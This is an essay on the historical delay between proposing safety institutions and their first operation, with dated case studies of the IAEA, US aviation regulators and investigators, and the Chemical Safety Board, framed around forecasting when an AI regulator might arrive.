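# How long safety institutions take to arrive after they are first proposed

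## What counts as a safety institution, and how its lag is measured

A safety institution is a standing body, with its own staff and mandate, that works to prevent, test for, investigate or police a class of harm. Examples include aviation authorities, drug regulators and nuclear inspectorates. Many opened only years after they were first proposed, and the delay matters to anyone whose plans depend on a body that does not exist yet. For example, someone judging a prediction that an AI regulator will be at work by 2029 would want to know how long such bodies usually take to open.

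How long a safety institution takes to arrive depends on what counts as a regulator and which two dates are compared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, took 3.6 years, 11.7 years or more than 25 years to arrive, and there is a respectable case for each figure. For a body proposed in 2025, an arrival date of 2029 looks reasonable only if we use the lowest figure.

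### Kinds of body

People use "regulator" loosely for bodies that are not equally hard to set up. In the strict sense, a regulator grants or refuses licences, or orders companies to correct faults; the US Federal Aviation Administration does both. These powers limit what firms may do with their own products, so a government normally needs a statute to confer them, which the firms have a reason to resist. An investigation board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, works out why an accident happened and recommends changes. It needs legal access to wreckage, records and witnesses, but it cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, so industry has less to fear from it.

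A testing institute examines products or measures hazards. Where companies hand over their products willingly, a minister can start one with a budget and a director. An incident-reporting system needs even less, only an office that collects accounts of errors and near misses and looks for patterns in them. But pilots and nurses will not report their own mistakes to someone who may punish them, and a credible promise of immunity sometimes requires a law. An international inspectorate needs the most, because its staff enter facilities in other countries to check that governments are keeping an agreement. It requires a treaty, enough ratifications to bring the treaty into force, and then the cooperation of each country it plans to inspect.

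Testing institutes and reporting systems therefore probably come fastest and inspectorates slowest. This is a guess based on how governments make such bodies, not on a count of cases, but some scattered evidence fits it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares several possible institutions for AI, including an agency modelled on the IAEA. It says that a few national measures, including Britain's AI Safety Institute, changed the field in little over a year, while the international regime for nuclear energy took decades.

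The figures for treaties are firmer. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. The number of parties also affects how long agreement takes. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% cut in tariffs within eight months; in the round that opened in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. None of these agreements created an inspectorate, but an inspectorate needs a treaty first, so its lag includes the treaty's delays.

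Many bodies do two or three of these jobs at once. The simplest way to sort them is by the strongest power each one holds, because its opponents will have fought over that power. The definition excludes purely advisory panels, such as a committee that writes recommendations and disbands, because they don't police anything. For AI, the usual term is "oversight body", meaning a safety institution that covers the companies or systems of one technology.

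### Four dates and three intervals

An institution arrives in stages, so four dates matter in measuring its lag. The first serious proposal is the earliest published proposal that names a body and its function and comes from an official, a legislator, an expert panel or a scholarly work. Legal creation is the date of the statute, treaty or order that establishes the body. For a treaty, this is the day it enters into force, since a signed treaty without ratifications does not yet establish the body. First operation is the date on which the body, staffed and funded, began its main task, which may be well after its opening ceremony. Full powers is the date from which the body can use the strongest powers its founding text gives it.

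The lag, unless one names another pair of dates, runs from the first serious proposal to first operation. It is the sum of three intervals:

lag = (proposal to trigger) + (trigger to legal creation) + (legal creation to first operation)

A trigger is an event, such as a plane crash, a bank run or a mass poisoning, after which a stalled or new proposal moves quickly to legal creation.

Measuring the lag in parts is useful because the parts have different causes. How long a proposal lies idle depends largely on events that nobody schedules. Once a legislature wants to create a body, the pace depends on its procedures and the strength of the opposition. After that, the body needs money, staff and rules. A forecaster estimating when an AI regulator will arrive therefore needs to know how far the proposal has come. If parliament passed the law last month, only the hiring and rule-writing remain,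 and an average of whole lags will badly overstate the remaining wait. If no trigger has occurred, the idle period may be most of the wait, and its length cannot be predicted from a government's timetable. Some bodies arrive without an identifiable trigger, in which case the first two intervals merge.

The lag does not include the time an institution takes to gain full powers, but a claim about 2029 may depend on when it gains them. The colleague may mean that a law will have been enacted, that an office will be open, or that officials will be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. These events can be years apart, so two people who agree about the politics may still give different dates if they are forecasting different events.

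### Learning from past cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. If experts had proposed 20 accident boards and 6 were operating within five years, the five-year base rate would be 30%. The cases judged comparable are called the reference class, and most of the disagreement is about which cases belong in it. Someone who thinks of AI as a risky product will choose drug regulators, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon will choose nuclear inspectors and may get a very different base rate. A class limited to close matches may contain only three or four institutions. Adding more makes the average steadier, but the cases then have less in common.

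Some proposed bodies still do not exist. Statisticians call these cases censored, because only the minimum wait is known. Leaving them out makes the lag look too short, since the slowest bodies are the most likely to be missing. Suppose that three bodies took 2, 4 and 6 years, while two others, first proposed 15 and 20 years ago, have not been built. The three finished cases average 4 years. Including the other two at their minimum waits raises the average to 9.4 years, and it will keep rising until both bodies open. The median rises from 4 to 6 years and stays there however long those two take, which is one reason why survival estimates, which account for unfinished waits, are often reported as medians.

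No formula can correct for cases that nobody remembers. Existing agencies write histories and keep archives, but a proposal that died in committee has no staff to preserve its record. Any collection of cases is therefore likely to include too few failures, which will make lags look somewhat shorter than they were.

### Rules for dating a case

Researchers call the turning of histories into numbers coding, and a coder has to settle a few matters before subtracting anything.

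One choice is whether the clock starts at the first mention of an idea or at the first detailed plan. The first mention shows how long somebody had seen the need, but ideas are easy to mention, and a historian who keeps looking will often find an earlier one. For example, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its list of proposals for international control of atomic energy with a memorandum of July 1944. In it, the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt towards such control, without specifics on how it would operate. Two months later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, suggested inspections through an international organisation. The public could not have read either document, because the bomb was still a secret.

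A detailed plan is easier to date and closer to what forecasters have to work with today. But officials often work out the details only when the politics are nearly settled, so measuring from that point understates the lag. The definition of a first serious proposal is a compromise between a rough idea and a detailed plan. The proposal must be published, name a body and state its function, but it doesn't need to include a draft statute.

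Governments often give a new job to an existing agency. Someone who wants to know when anybody will be able to inspect a factory doesn't care which agency does it, which is a reason to count new powers as a new case. The reasons against are that an existing agency already has lawyers, a building and a budget, which shortens the time from law to first operation, and that agencies gain minor powers all the time. A fair rule is to count the grant as a new institution when it brings a separate mandate and separate staff, and otherwise to list it in the existing agency's record, under full powers.

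An institution that a later government abolished still belongs in the data, because it shows how long creation took, and dropping it would limit the sample to institutions with strong protectors. Coders measure its lag as they would for any other institution and record the date of abolition in a separate column. They need that date because a forecast that a regulator will exist in 2029 would be wrong if one opened in 2027 and closed in 2028. A successor counts as a new case, with its own first serious proposal.

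### A worked example: the International Atomic Energy Agency

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and William Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) treats it as the first international proposal against the spread of nuclear weapons, though its wording is more modest than that description suggests. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders asked for a United Nations commission to prepare recommendations, including some for "effective safeguards by way of inspection", but did not specify who would carry out the inspections.

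The United Nations approved the commission on 24 January 1946, only ten weeks after the declaration, according to *When the IAEA was born* by Goldschmidt, a French chemist who took part in the negotiations. The commission was a committee of national delegates. It met over 200 times, told the Security Council in 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and never inspected anything. Coding it as a safety institution, with a lag of 0.2 years, would therefore be a mistake.

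The first published plan for a body with real powers was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, dated 16 March 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent it to the US government. Its central proposal was an international agency called the Atomic Development Authority. According to the summary in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the agency would carry out every intrinsically dangerous nuclear operation itself and let nations do the harmless ones under licence.

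Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented it with a harsher version of the March plan. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) dates his speech to 14 June, while Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* dates it to 13 June. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to block the punishment by using its Security Council veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the March plan had. The Soviet Union replied within days that existing weapons should be eliminated before controls were introduced. On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it needed Soviet support.

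Nothing came of it for almost seven years, until several things changed. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so secrecy had plainly failed. Stalin died in March 1953. On 12 August the Soviet Union set off what US officials took for a hydrogen bomb. By September, according to Fischer, President Eisenhower had thought of creating a common pool of nuclear material for peaceful use. He proposed it to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his Atoms for Peace speech.

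If we have to name a trigger, the August test is the best candidate, though American companies' fear of losing foreign markets also contributed. The speech is a poor choice because it was itself a proposal, and if a proposal could count as its own trigger, every successful proposal would have an idle period of zero.

Eight Western and uranium-producing countries began negotiating the IAEA's Statute in Washington in early 1955. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July of that year, and twelve countries settled most of the wording between February and April 1956. The conference that followed almost broke down over who would control the plutonium produced in a country's reactors, but Goldschmidt and a Swiss colleague offered a compromise. IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016) reports that 81 nations approved the Statute on 23 October 1956 and that it entered into force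 on 29 July 1957. By then 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

The Agency's Statute gives it two tasks, to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to see that its help serves no military purpose. The promotional work started quickly, but the second task, which makes the Agency a safety institution, started slowly. In June 1958 its Board of Governors voted down, by 17 to 6, an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division. The division's first member, a Canadian physicist, arrived the next month. In January 1959 the Board approved special safeguards for a single Japanese research reactor. General rules followed in January 1961, and they covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat. Fischer reports that the first inspection took place in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

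The first interval, from the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Soviet test, is 7.4 years. The second, from the test to the Statute's entry into force, is 4.0 years, and the third, from there to the first inspection, is about 5. The total lag is a little over 16 years. A coder who counts the Agency as operating once it had a director, a budget and a programme, in October 1957, will get a lag of between 11 and 12 years.

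The Agency took longer still to gain full powers. In November 1958 the United States signed an agreement with EURATOM, the nuclear community of six West European states, that in effect left those states to inspect themselves. The Agency's inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The Soviet Union opposed the Agency's safeguards until June 1963, when it began supporting them. The rules then expanded to cover large reactors, the reprocessing plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and fuel factories.

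Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), safeguards covered particular plants and shipments. The treaty, in force from March 1970, obliged every member state without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee of 48 states wrote the terms in eight months, and the Board approved them in the spring of 1971. Even so, the agreements with the big industrial states took years to come into force. The one with EURATOM's five states without nuclear weapons did so in February 1977, and Japan's in December that year.

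It is reasonable to count 1971 when measuring the original Agency's lag. The Statute had always allowed the Agency to apply safeguards to a multilateral arrangement if the parties asked, and the NPT was such an arrangement. This largely answers the objection that the NPT gave the Agency new powers. The power had gone unused because no one had requested it, and the date of full powers is meant to record when that kind of delay ends.

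Years to the arrival of the IAEA, by choice of dates:

| Clock starts | Statute in force, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | Comprehensive safeguards approved, spring 1971 | In force for EURATOM's non-nuclear states, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman–Attlee–King declaration, November 1945 | 11.7 | 16–17 | over 25 | 31 |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | 11.4 | 16–17 | 25 | 31 |
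| Atoms for Peace speech, December 1953 | 3.6 | 8–9 | 17 | 23 |

The longest estimate of the lag is almost nine times the shortest, even if every estimate uses correct facts. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether one starts counting in 1953 and whether one stops at the treaty or when the inspectors arrive. Starting from the declaration rather than the report makes little difference.

A casual reader will see a lag of 3.6 years for the IAEA, counted from Eisenhower's speech. The IAEA's *History* names the speech as the Agency's genesis, and so does Fischer, though he adds that many of the ideas had earlier roots. An institution naturally dates itself from the proposal that succeeded. Goldschmidt (1977), who had sat through an earlier attempt that failed, counted from that failure in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* and got more than ten years. His method is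 the right one for a forecaster, because nobody in 1946 could have known which proposal would succeed, and a forecaster in 2026 is in the same position.

The short figure is also suspect because Eisenhower got his agency quickly in part by asking for much less than the 1946 proposal had. He told the General Assembly that his plan could go ahead without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection and control would arouse. The authority proposed in 1946 would have owned uranium and run reactors. Goldschmidt recalls that by 1947 the Western plan also let it set yearly mining quotas and gave it the sole right to make nuclear explosives, so that its scientists would recognise forbidden work.

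The Agency of 1957 had nothing of the kind. A state that joined had to accept safeguards only if it also took the Agency's help. Under the 1961 rules, a government could refuse an inspector, was entitled to at least a week's notice of an ordinary visit, and chose the inspector's route into the country. A serious breach went to the Security Council, where the permanent members still had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had considered a system of this type, in which inspectors checked plants run by national governments, and rejected it as inadequate.

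The Agency's powers grew over time, as Belfield notes in proposing that an AI agency might also start small, but they did not grow into those planned in 1946. Its work today is closer to a rival Soviet proposal of June 1947, under which states would report on their nuclear programmes and open them to periodic inspection. The Western powers rejected that proposal as too weak. Goldschmidt, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), remarks on how much it resembled the NPT. Nearly 24 years passed between the proposal and the approval of comprehensive safeguards.

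The coder must decide how closely a body has to resemble the first proposal to count as its arrival. If the resemblance must be close, the IAEA does not fulfil the 1946 plan, and the Atomic Development Authority is a censored case, still unbuilt after more than 80 years. If any body with a similar purpose will do, the IAEA counts as a success, but the record omits the proposed powers it never received. It is better to match bodies by function, so that the IAEA counts, and to record next to the lag how much of the proposed power arrived with it. A forecast that an AI regulator will exist by 2029 needs a similar note on the regulator's powers, because a weaker body than anyone had in mind when asking the question might make the forecast true.

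## Aviation: regulators, crash investigators and incident reporting

The United States created a federal aviation regulator in 1926, a separate crash investigator in 1938 and a national system for reporting near misses in 1976. Congress and the White House later rebuilt the first two more than once. The delay between proposal and creation ranged from about one year to about ten, and most of the short delays were for bodies that inherited staff and duties from an older agency. The 1926 regulator, which took six and a half years, is therefore the best guide to how long it takes to create a regulator where none exists.

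### The first regulator

After the First World War, the US government sold surplus military aircraft with almost no control over where the buyers flew them. Aircraft manufacturers were among the first to ask for federal rules. Shortly before the armistice of November 1918, the general manager of their trade association wrote to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body, to suggest a law regulating civil flying. According to NASA, which later absorbed the committee, the committee's annual report recommended such a law within three weeks of the armistice. On 26 February 1919, President Wilson asked Congress for emergency legislation to let the Secretary of Commerce license flying between states. Congress did not take up the request before its session ended a week later.

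Unlike those two proposals, Congressman Julius Kahn's bill of 13 May 1920 named a new body, a bureau in the Department of Commerce that would regulate air commerce. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1921) printed a version with its own amendments, in which a commissioner would license aircraft, pilots and airfields and could revoke the licences. Congress enacted a quite similar law six years after Kahn's bill, so the delay should be measured from that bill. Measuring from Wilson's request would add a little over a year.

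Almost everyone involved wanted regulation, but they disagreed about who should do it, and this caused the delay. Followers of General Billy Mitchell, the deputy head of army aviation, wanted to take military flying away from the army and navy, and some of them wanted a single department for all aviation, civil and military. The army, the navy and the advisory committee opposed this. Both sides could block bills but not pass them. The Senate passed a compromise in February 1922, but it died in a House committee whose chairman preferred to write his own bill. Several later bills would have moved the advisory committee into the Department of Commerce, so the committee opposed them, even though it had begun the campaign for regulation and badly wanted a law. Some people also doubted whether the Constitution let the federal government regulate flights within a single state.

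Some of a regulator's work began five years before the regulator existed, though only for owners who wanted insurance. In 1921, according to *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), the National Aircraft Underwriters Association began requiring insured aircraft to register with Underwriters Laboratories, a private certification company that inspected planes and tested pilots.

Two developments in 1925 ended the deadlock. A new law let the Post Office pay private airlines to carry mail, which brought serious investors into the business. In September, the navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, days after a navy seaplane had gone missing on its way to Hawaii, and Mitchell publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect. President Coolidge had him court-martialled and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's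 *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, Coolidge also wanted to regain control of the debate, because a House committee under Florian Lampert looked likely to recommend the single department that he opposed.

According to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and published its report just over a month after it first met. The board proposed a Bureau of Air Navigation in the Department of Commerce. Lampert's committee eventually proposed one too, according to the summary in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926). Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, less than nine months after the *Shenandoah* went down.

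The accidents were an odd trigger for the Act, since no airline passenger had died in either one and the Act did nothing about navy airships. They mattered because they made aviation policy an embarrassment to the president, who then pushed for a bill that had existed for years without passing.

William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had drafted much of the House bill, became head of the new Aeronautics Branch in August 1926, according to the FAA's *First Pilots License*. That is too early to count as first operation, because he had nothing yet to enforce. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* dates the Branch's first airworthiness inspection to 7 December 1926 and its first regulations to 31 December. MacCracken received the first pilot's licence in April 1927, after Orville Wright had turned it down. Owners and pilots who had applied on time could fly unlicensed until 1 July 1927, so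 full powers date from then.

The first inspection took place 6.6 years after Kahn's bill. The proposal lay idle for 5.3 of those years, passing the law took 0.7, and opening the institution took 0.6.

### The Federal Aviation Agency

By the mid-1950s, several government bodies shared control of US aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, while the Civil Aeronautics Administration, in the Department of Commerce, enforced them and directed civil traffic. The army, navy and air force each ran their own systems. President Truman had set up a committee to coordinate them, but Elwood "Pete" Quesada, a retired general, called it an "abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest".

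The US government began the work that led to the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Short histories of the agency usually start with that collision, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* traces the agency to January 1955, when Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained that nobody had taken a good look at the future of air transport. A group of outside experts recommended a large official study that December, and Eisenhower appointed Edward "Ted" Curtis, a retired general, to run it in February 1956.

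The Grand Canyon disaster did hurry Curtis, who sent in an interim report in April 1957 asking for a temporary Airways Modernization Board to start designing a common traffic control system. The Cabinet approved the proposal in two days, and Eisenhower signed the law creating the board on 14 August. Curtis's final report, in May, proposed an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage civil and military traffic together and write the safety rules. He noted that, apart from radar around the big airports, controllers were using much the same system as twenty years earlier, when the standard airliner cruised at about 160 miles an hour.

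Eisenhower and Quesada, who had succeeded Curtis, had planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959. On 21 April 1958, an air force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and on 20 May a military trainer hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Committee chairmen in both houses introduced bills the next day. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, and the agency it created opened on 31 December.

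This case allows an unusually good estimate of how much a trigger speeds up an institution's arrival. The administration already had a date in mind for the bill, so we can say that the two collisions brought it forward by seven or eight months. They may have saved more time than that, since both houses then passed the bill by voice vote within three months, and an ordinary session might have been slower. But a bill was coming anyway, so a reader who saw only the dates would exaggerate the crashes' part in creating the agency.

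The Federal Aviation Agency opened only 1.6 years after the final Curtis report, but someone had urged a single air-safety agency at least twenty years before Curtis wrote. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created one, an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority that licensed, certified and wrote rules for civil flying. In 1940 President Roosevelt split it into the two civil bodies that still existed when Curtis wrote. Someone very probably proposed reuniting them in the intervening 17 years. Finding such a proposal would lengthen the lag, to at most about 18.5 years if it was written as soon as the Authority was split.

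Mitchell's followers had wanted a single department even earlier, but their proposal is a poor match because the department would have run air forces as well as regulating airlines. Curtis's plan was new in putting civil and military traffic in the same airspace under one manager, and 1.6 years is a fair figure for that idea's lag. The rest of the agency reunited functions from older bodies, where its inspectors and controllers already worked, which helps explain why it could open just four months after the Act.

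### Taking crash investigation away from the regulator

The Air Commerce Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for both preventing and investigating crashes. It told him to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents" (quoted in Vascik, Oye and McCray, 2014, *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*). Despite this requirement, the Aeronautics Branch kept its findings secret for almost five years. It began publishing them only after an airliner lost a wing and crashed in Kansas on 31 March 1931, killing Knute Rockne, a famous football coach.

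The case for a separate crash investigator is that the regulator may have helped cause the crash. A weak rule, a faulty radio beacon or a certificate that an inspector should have refused may each contribute to a crash, and an agency that investigates its own work has a reason to blame the pilot. The Department of Commerce had a second conflict of interest because its job was also to help the industry grow.

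Both worries became acute in 1935, when an airliner crash killed Bronson Cutting, a US senator. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation* describes two inquiries into the crash. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Branch had by then become, put most of the blame on the airline. Congress's own investigators found fault with the Bureau's procedures and navigation aids, and concluded that it was too close to the companies to be objective. Congress was not a neutral judge either, since it had lost a member. The regulator had not always shielded manufacturers. After the Rockne crash, it had blamed the design of the Fokker aircraft and barred the model from carrying passengers until the maker fixed it. But in the Cutting case the Bureau was judging its own beacons, so even an honest verdict on them would not have been convincing.

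The Civil Aeronautics Act of 23 June 1938 created a three-member Air Safety Board. According to the Centennial of Flight Commission, the Board was meant to investigate accidents entirely free from pressure by industry or government. But according to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*, it worked under the oversight of the new Civil Aeronautics Authority, reported its results to the Authority and needed the Authority's approval for its rules on how airlines should report accidents. Roosevelt's reorganisation abolished the Air Safety Board on 30 June 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. This restored the earlier conflict of interest.

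Congress ended part of this conflict of interest in 1958 by moving rule-writing to the FAA and leaving crash investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board. Curtis had advised giving the new agency both jobs. The Board's investigators now judged the FAA's rules instead of the Board's own, but the Board still set the airlines' routes and fares.

President Johnson proposed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in March 1966 as part of a reorganisation to create a Department of Transportation, not in response to a particular crash. Congress passed the law that October, and the Board started work on 1 April 1967. It had five members and was supposed to act independently, but it sat inside the same department as the FAA. Congress removed it from the department with the Transportation Safety Act of 1974, which took effect the following year. Congress's reason, as quoted in Business Jet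 Traveler, was that no federal agency could properly do the Board's work "unless it is totally separate and independent".

A successor counts as a new case, so the NTSB has a lag of 1.1 years, from Johnson's proposal to its first day. But the United States took almost 37 years to get a crash investigator that answered to no regulator, counting from 1938, when Congress accepted the principle. The shorter figure is useful for predicting how quickly a government can rearrange existing agencies, while the longer one is a better warning that a new investigator may not be independent from the start.

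### Reporting near misses

Most dangerous mistakes in flight don't end in a crash, so crash investigators don't learn of them unless the crew describes what happened. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, who headed crash investigation at the Civil Aeronautics Board, called for a way to collect these accounts anonymously, because pilots feared lawsuits and punishment. Some airlines ran their own schemes, but little came of the proposal nationally for eight years.

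On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

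The FAA started a shared reporting system in 1975 with a promise of limited immunity, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore agreed in August 1975 that NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish anyone, would receive the reports and remove the names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began taking reports in April 1976. The Centennial of Flight Commission dates the system to 1975, the year of the agreement. The commission counts more than 300,000 reports by 2001, which suggests that the pilots' fears had been the obstacle to reporting.

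The reporting system arrived about ten years after Allen's call and 16 months after the crash. It took longer than the first regulator, although reporting systems ought to be among the quickest institutions to set up. The likely reason is that near misses kill nobody and destroy no aircraft, so nobody outside the industry was pressing for action.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

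Governments agreed on an international air convention at the Paris peace conference in 1919, and it had its own commission, but the United States never joined. By 1944 it was obvious that long-range aircraft would carry passengers across oceans after the war, over countries with different signals, licences and maps. Early that year, Australia, New Zealand and Canada put forward plans for an international air authority. In November the United States gathered more than fifty governments in Chicago, where they signed a convention on 7 December.

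They also avoided the usual wait for ratifications by using an interim agreement, which governments could accept without ratifying. It set up a provisional organisation that was working by the summer of 1945. The permanent body took over when the convention entered into force on 4 April 1947. Work therefore began almost two years before the permanent body legally existed, the reverse of the usual order. Counting from early 1944, the provisional body took about a year and a half to arrive, and the permanent one a little over three years.

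The governments acted without a crash to prompt them, because a lack of common rules would cost every one of them money once the war ended. They also settled for a weaker organisation than the early plans had proposed. The Australian and New Zealand authority would have controlled the main international routes. The organisation that emerged sets technical standards, but a state that cannot comply may give notice that it does things differently, and the organisation had no inspectors to send. Eisenhower's atomic agency was also set up quickly after its plans were scaled back. Given both cases, it is risky to treat a fast treaty as evidence that a strong inspectorate could be set up as fast.

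### Is aviation unusually fast?

There is a good argument that aviation is a special case. An air crash kills many people at once in a place that photographers can reach, and the deaths are easy to count. Fear also drives away customers. In the 1920s a nervous traveller could take the train instead, and Vascik and colleagues argue that federal standards helped to make flying credible to the public. They note that two regular passenger services opened within a year of the Air Commerce Act, though airlines were also earning money from new mail contracts, so the Act was not solely responsible. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Downs thinks this is not quite accurate, but aircraft manufacturers did lobby for the regulator at the start, which few industries have done.

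Safety regulation took longer to reach American railways than aviation. The American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024) describes federal safety rules for ships and trains as arriving last, after subsidies and economic regulation, when the industries were mature. The landmark railway safety law dates from 1893, more than sixty years after the first American passenger lines, while aviation had its regulator 12 years after its first scheduled airline.

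The dates, however, support a narrower claim, that crashes sped things up once a proposal was ready and people in power had taken an interest. The law creating the FAA came four months after the Las Vegas collision, and the agreement with NASA came eight months after the crash of flight 514. Even then the effect was uneven, since more than three years passed between Senator Cutting's death and the Act that followed it. Crashes did not reliably shorten the idle period before that stage. Pilots died throughout the early 1920s while Kahn's bill and its successors stalled, because the people who wanted a regulator could not agree on where to put it.

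The same historians report that critics have long called the FAA and its predecessors "tombstone" agencies, meaning that they act only after someone dies. They add that safer flying since 1978 has meant fewer accidents to prompt action. The speed at which aviation got its safety institutions therefore depended on frequent, visible deaths, and the industry's near misses show how slowly institutions arrive without them. For a technology whose harms are spread out or hard to trace, ten years may be a better starting guess than one or two, even if the industry resembles aviation in other ways.

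| Institution | First serious proposal | Legal creation | First operation | Full powers | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautics Branch | May 1920 | May 1926 | December 1926 | July 1927 | 6.6 |
| Air Safety Board | Probably 1935–38 | June 1938 | 1938–39 | Never fully independent; abolished June 1940 | Probably under 4 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Early 1944 | April 1947 | Summer 1945 (provisional) | April 1947 | About 1.5 |
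| Federal Aviation Agency | May 1957 | August 1958 | December 1958 | December 1958 | 1.6 (up to 18.5 if an earlier call for reunion counts) |
| National Transportation Safety Board | March 1966 | October 1966 | April 1967 | April 1967 (outside the department from 1975) | 1.1 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1966 | August 1975 (agreement) | April 1976 | April 1976 | About 10 |

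## Chemicals: accident investigation, testing powers and weapons inspection

In the American aviation cases, the new body opened within about seven months of the law creating it. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions, fires and toxic leaks at industrial plants, took more than seven years because it didn't have enough money to open, though its law remained in force. Three other chemical bodies, two for testing and one for weapons inspection, also took seven years or more to arrive, but most of their delay came before the law.

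### From Bhopal to a law

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas over the city. The gas killed more than 2,000 people outright, according to Johnson (2017) in *America’s Industrial Accident Investigators*. The American company Union Carbide controlled the plant and used the same chemical at similar plants in the United States. Frank Lautenberg, a senator from New Jersey, feared a similar disaster there. Congress first responded in October 1986 with a law that required companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they kept, but the law did not create an accident investigator.

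The earliest firm date for a proposed board is 18 February 1988, when Jim Burnett, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote to a Senate committee about how his agency would share information with a "CSHIB", or Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which is still the Board's full name. The committee quoted his letter in a 1989 report, which forms part of the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. Burnett was commenting on someone else's plan, so the first serious proposal must be a little older, and it probably appeared in one of the clean-air bills of 1987. Counting from his letter therefore gives a minimum lag. If the board was first proposed immediately after Bhopal, the lag would be 3.2 years longer.

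Poje and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Role of the Chemical Safety Board in Preventing Chemical Accidents*, trace the law to Bhopal and to a series of American accidents in 1987–1989. Both men were members of the Board. A refinery in Texas City leaked acid in October 1987, before Burnett's letter, but the Shell refinery at Norco, Louisiana, exploded in May 1988, and the Phillips plant at Pasadena, Texas, exploded in October 1989, killing 23 people. A fourth plant on their list, at Channelview, Texas, exploded in July 1990, after both houses had passed their clean-air bills. The accidents after Burnett's letter may have helped keep the Board in the bill, but they came too late to have inspired it.

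The Senate committee wanted an investigator modelled on the NTSB, with no power to fine companies. It saw the same conflict of interest as in aviation, and also worried that a regulator's investigators would look for violations and miss causes that broke no rule. It doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would use its new powers to prevent accidents unless pushed. The Board would therefore recommend rules, and the head of the EPA would have to respond publicly to each recommendation.

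An earlier version of the bill let the EPA and the Labor Department choose four of the Board's five members. The committee thought this would compromise the Board, so it gave all the appointments to the president, subject to the Senate's consent. The committee also planned to let the Board use the EPA's accounting and personnel offices so that it could start work sooner, but these measures did not get the Board a budget.

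President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 15 November 1990, 2.7 years after Burnett's letter. The Board was a small part of a very long law about smog, acid rain and toxic emissions, so few members of Congress can have based their vote on it. This made the provision easy to pass, but the vote was therefore weak evidence of support for the Board.

### Seven years without a budget

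Bush left office in January 1993, before the Board had opened. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997), President Clinton appointed members in 1994, but they had no money to operate. Crow's *Chemical safety board* (1998) dates the Board's creation to the mid-1990s, which the statute rules out. Crow also credits Bush with appointing three members, but this is hard to reconcile with the testimony of the Board's chairman, who told the Senate that he was confirmed in 1994.

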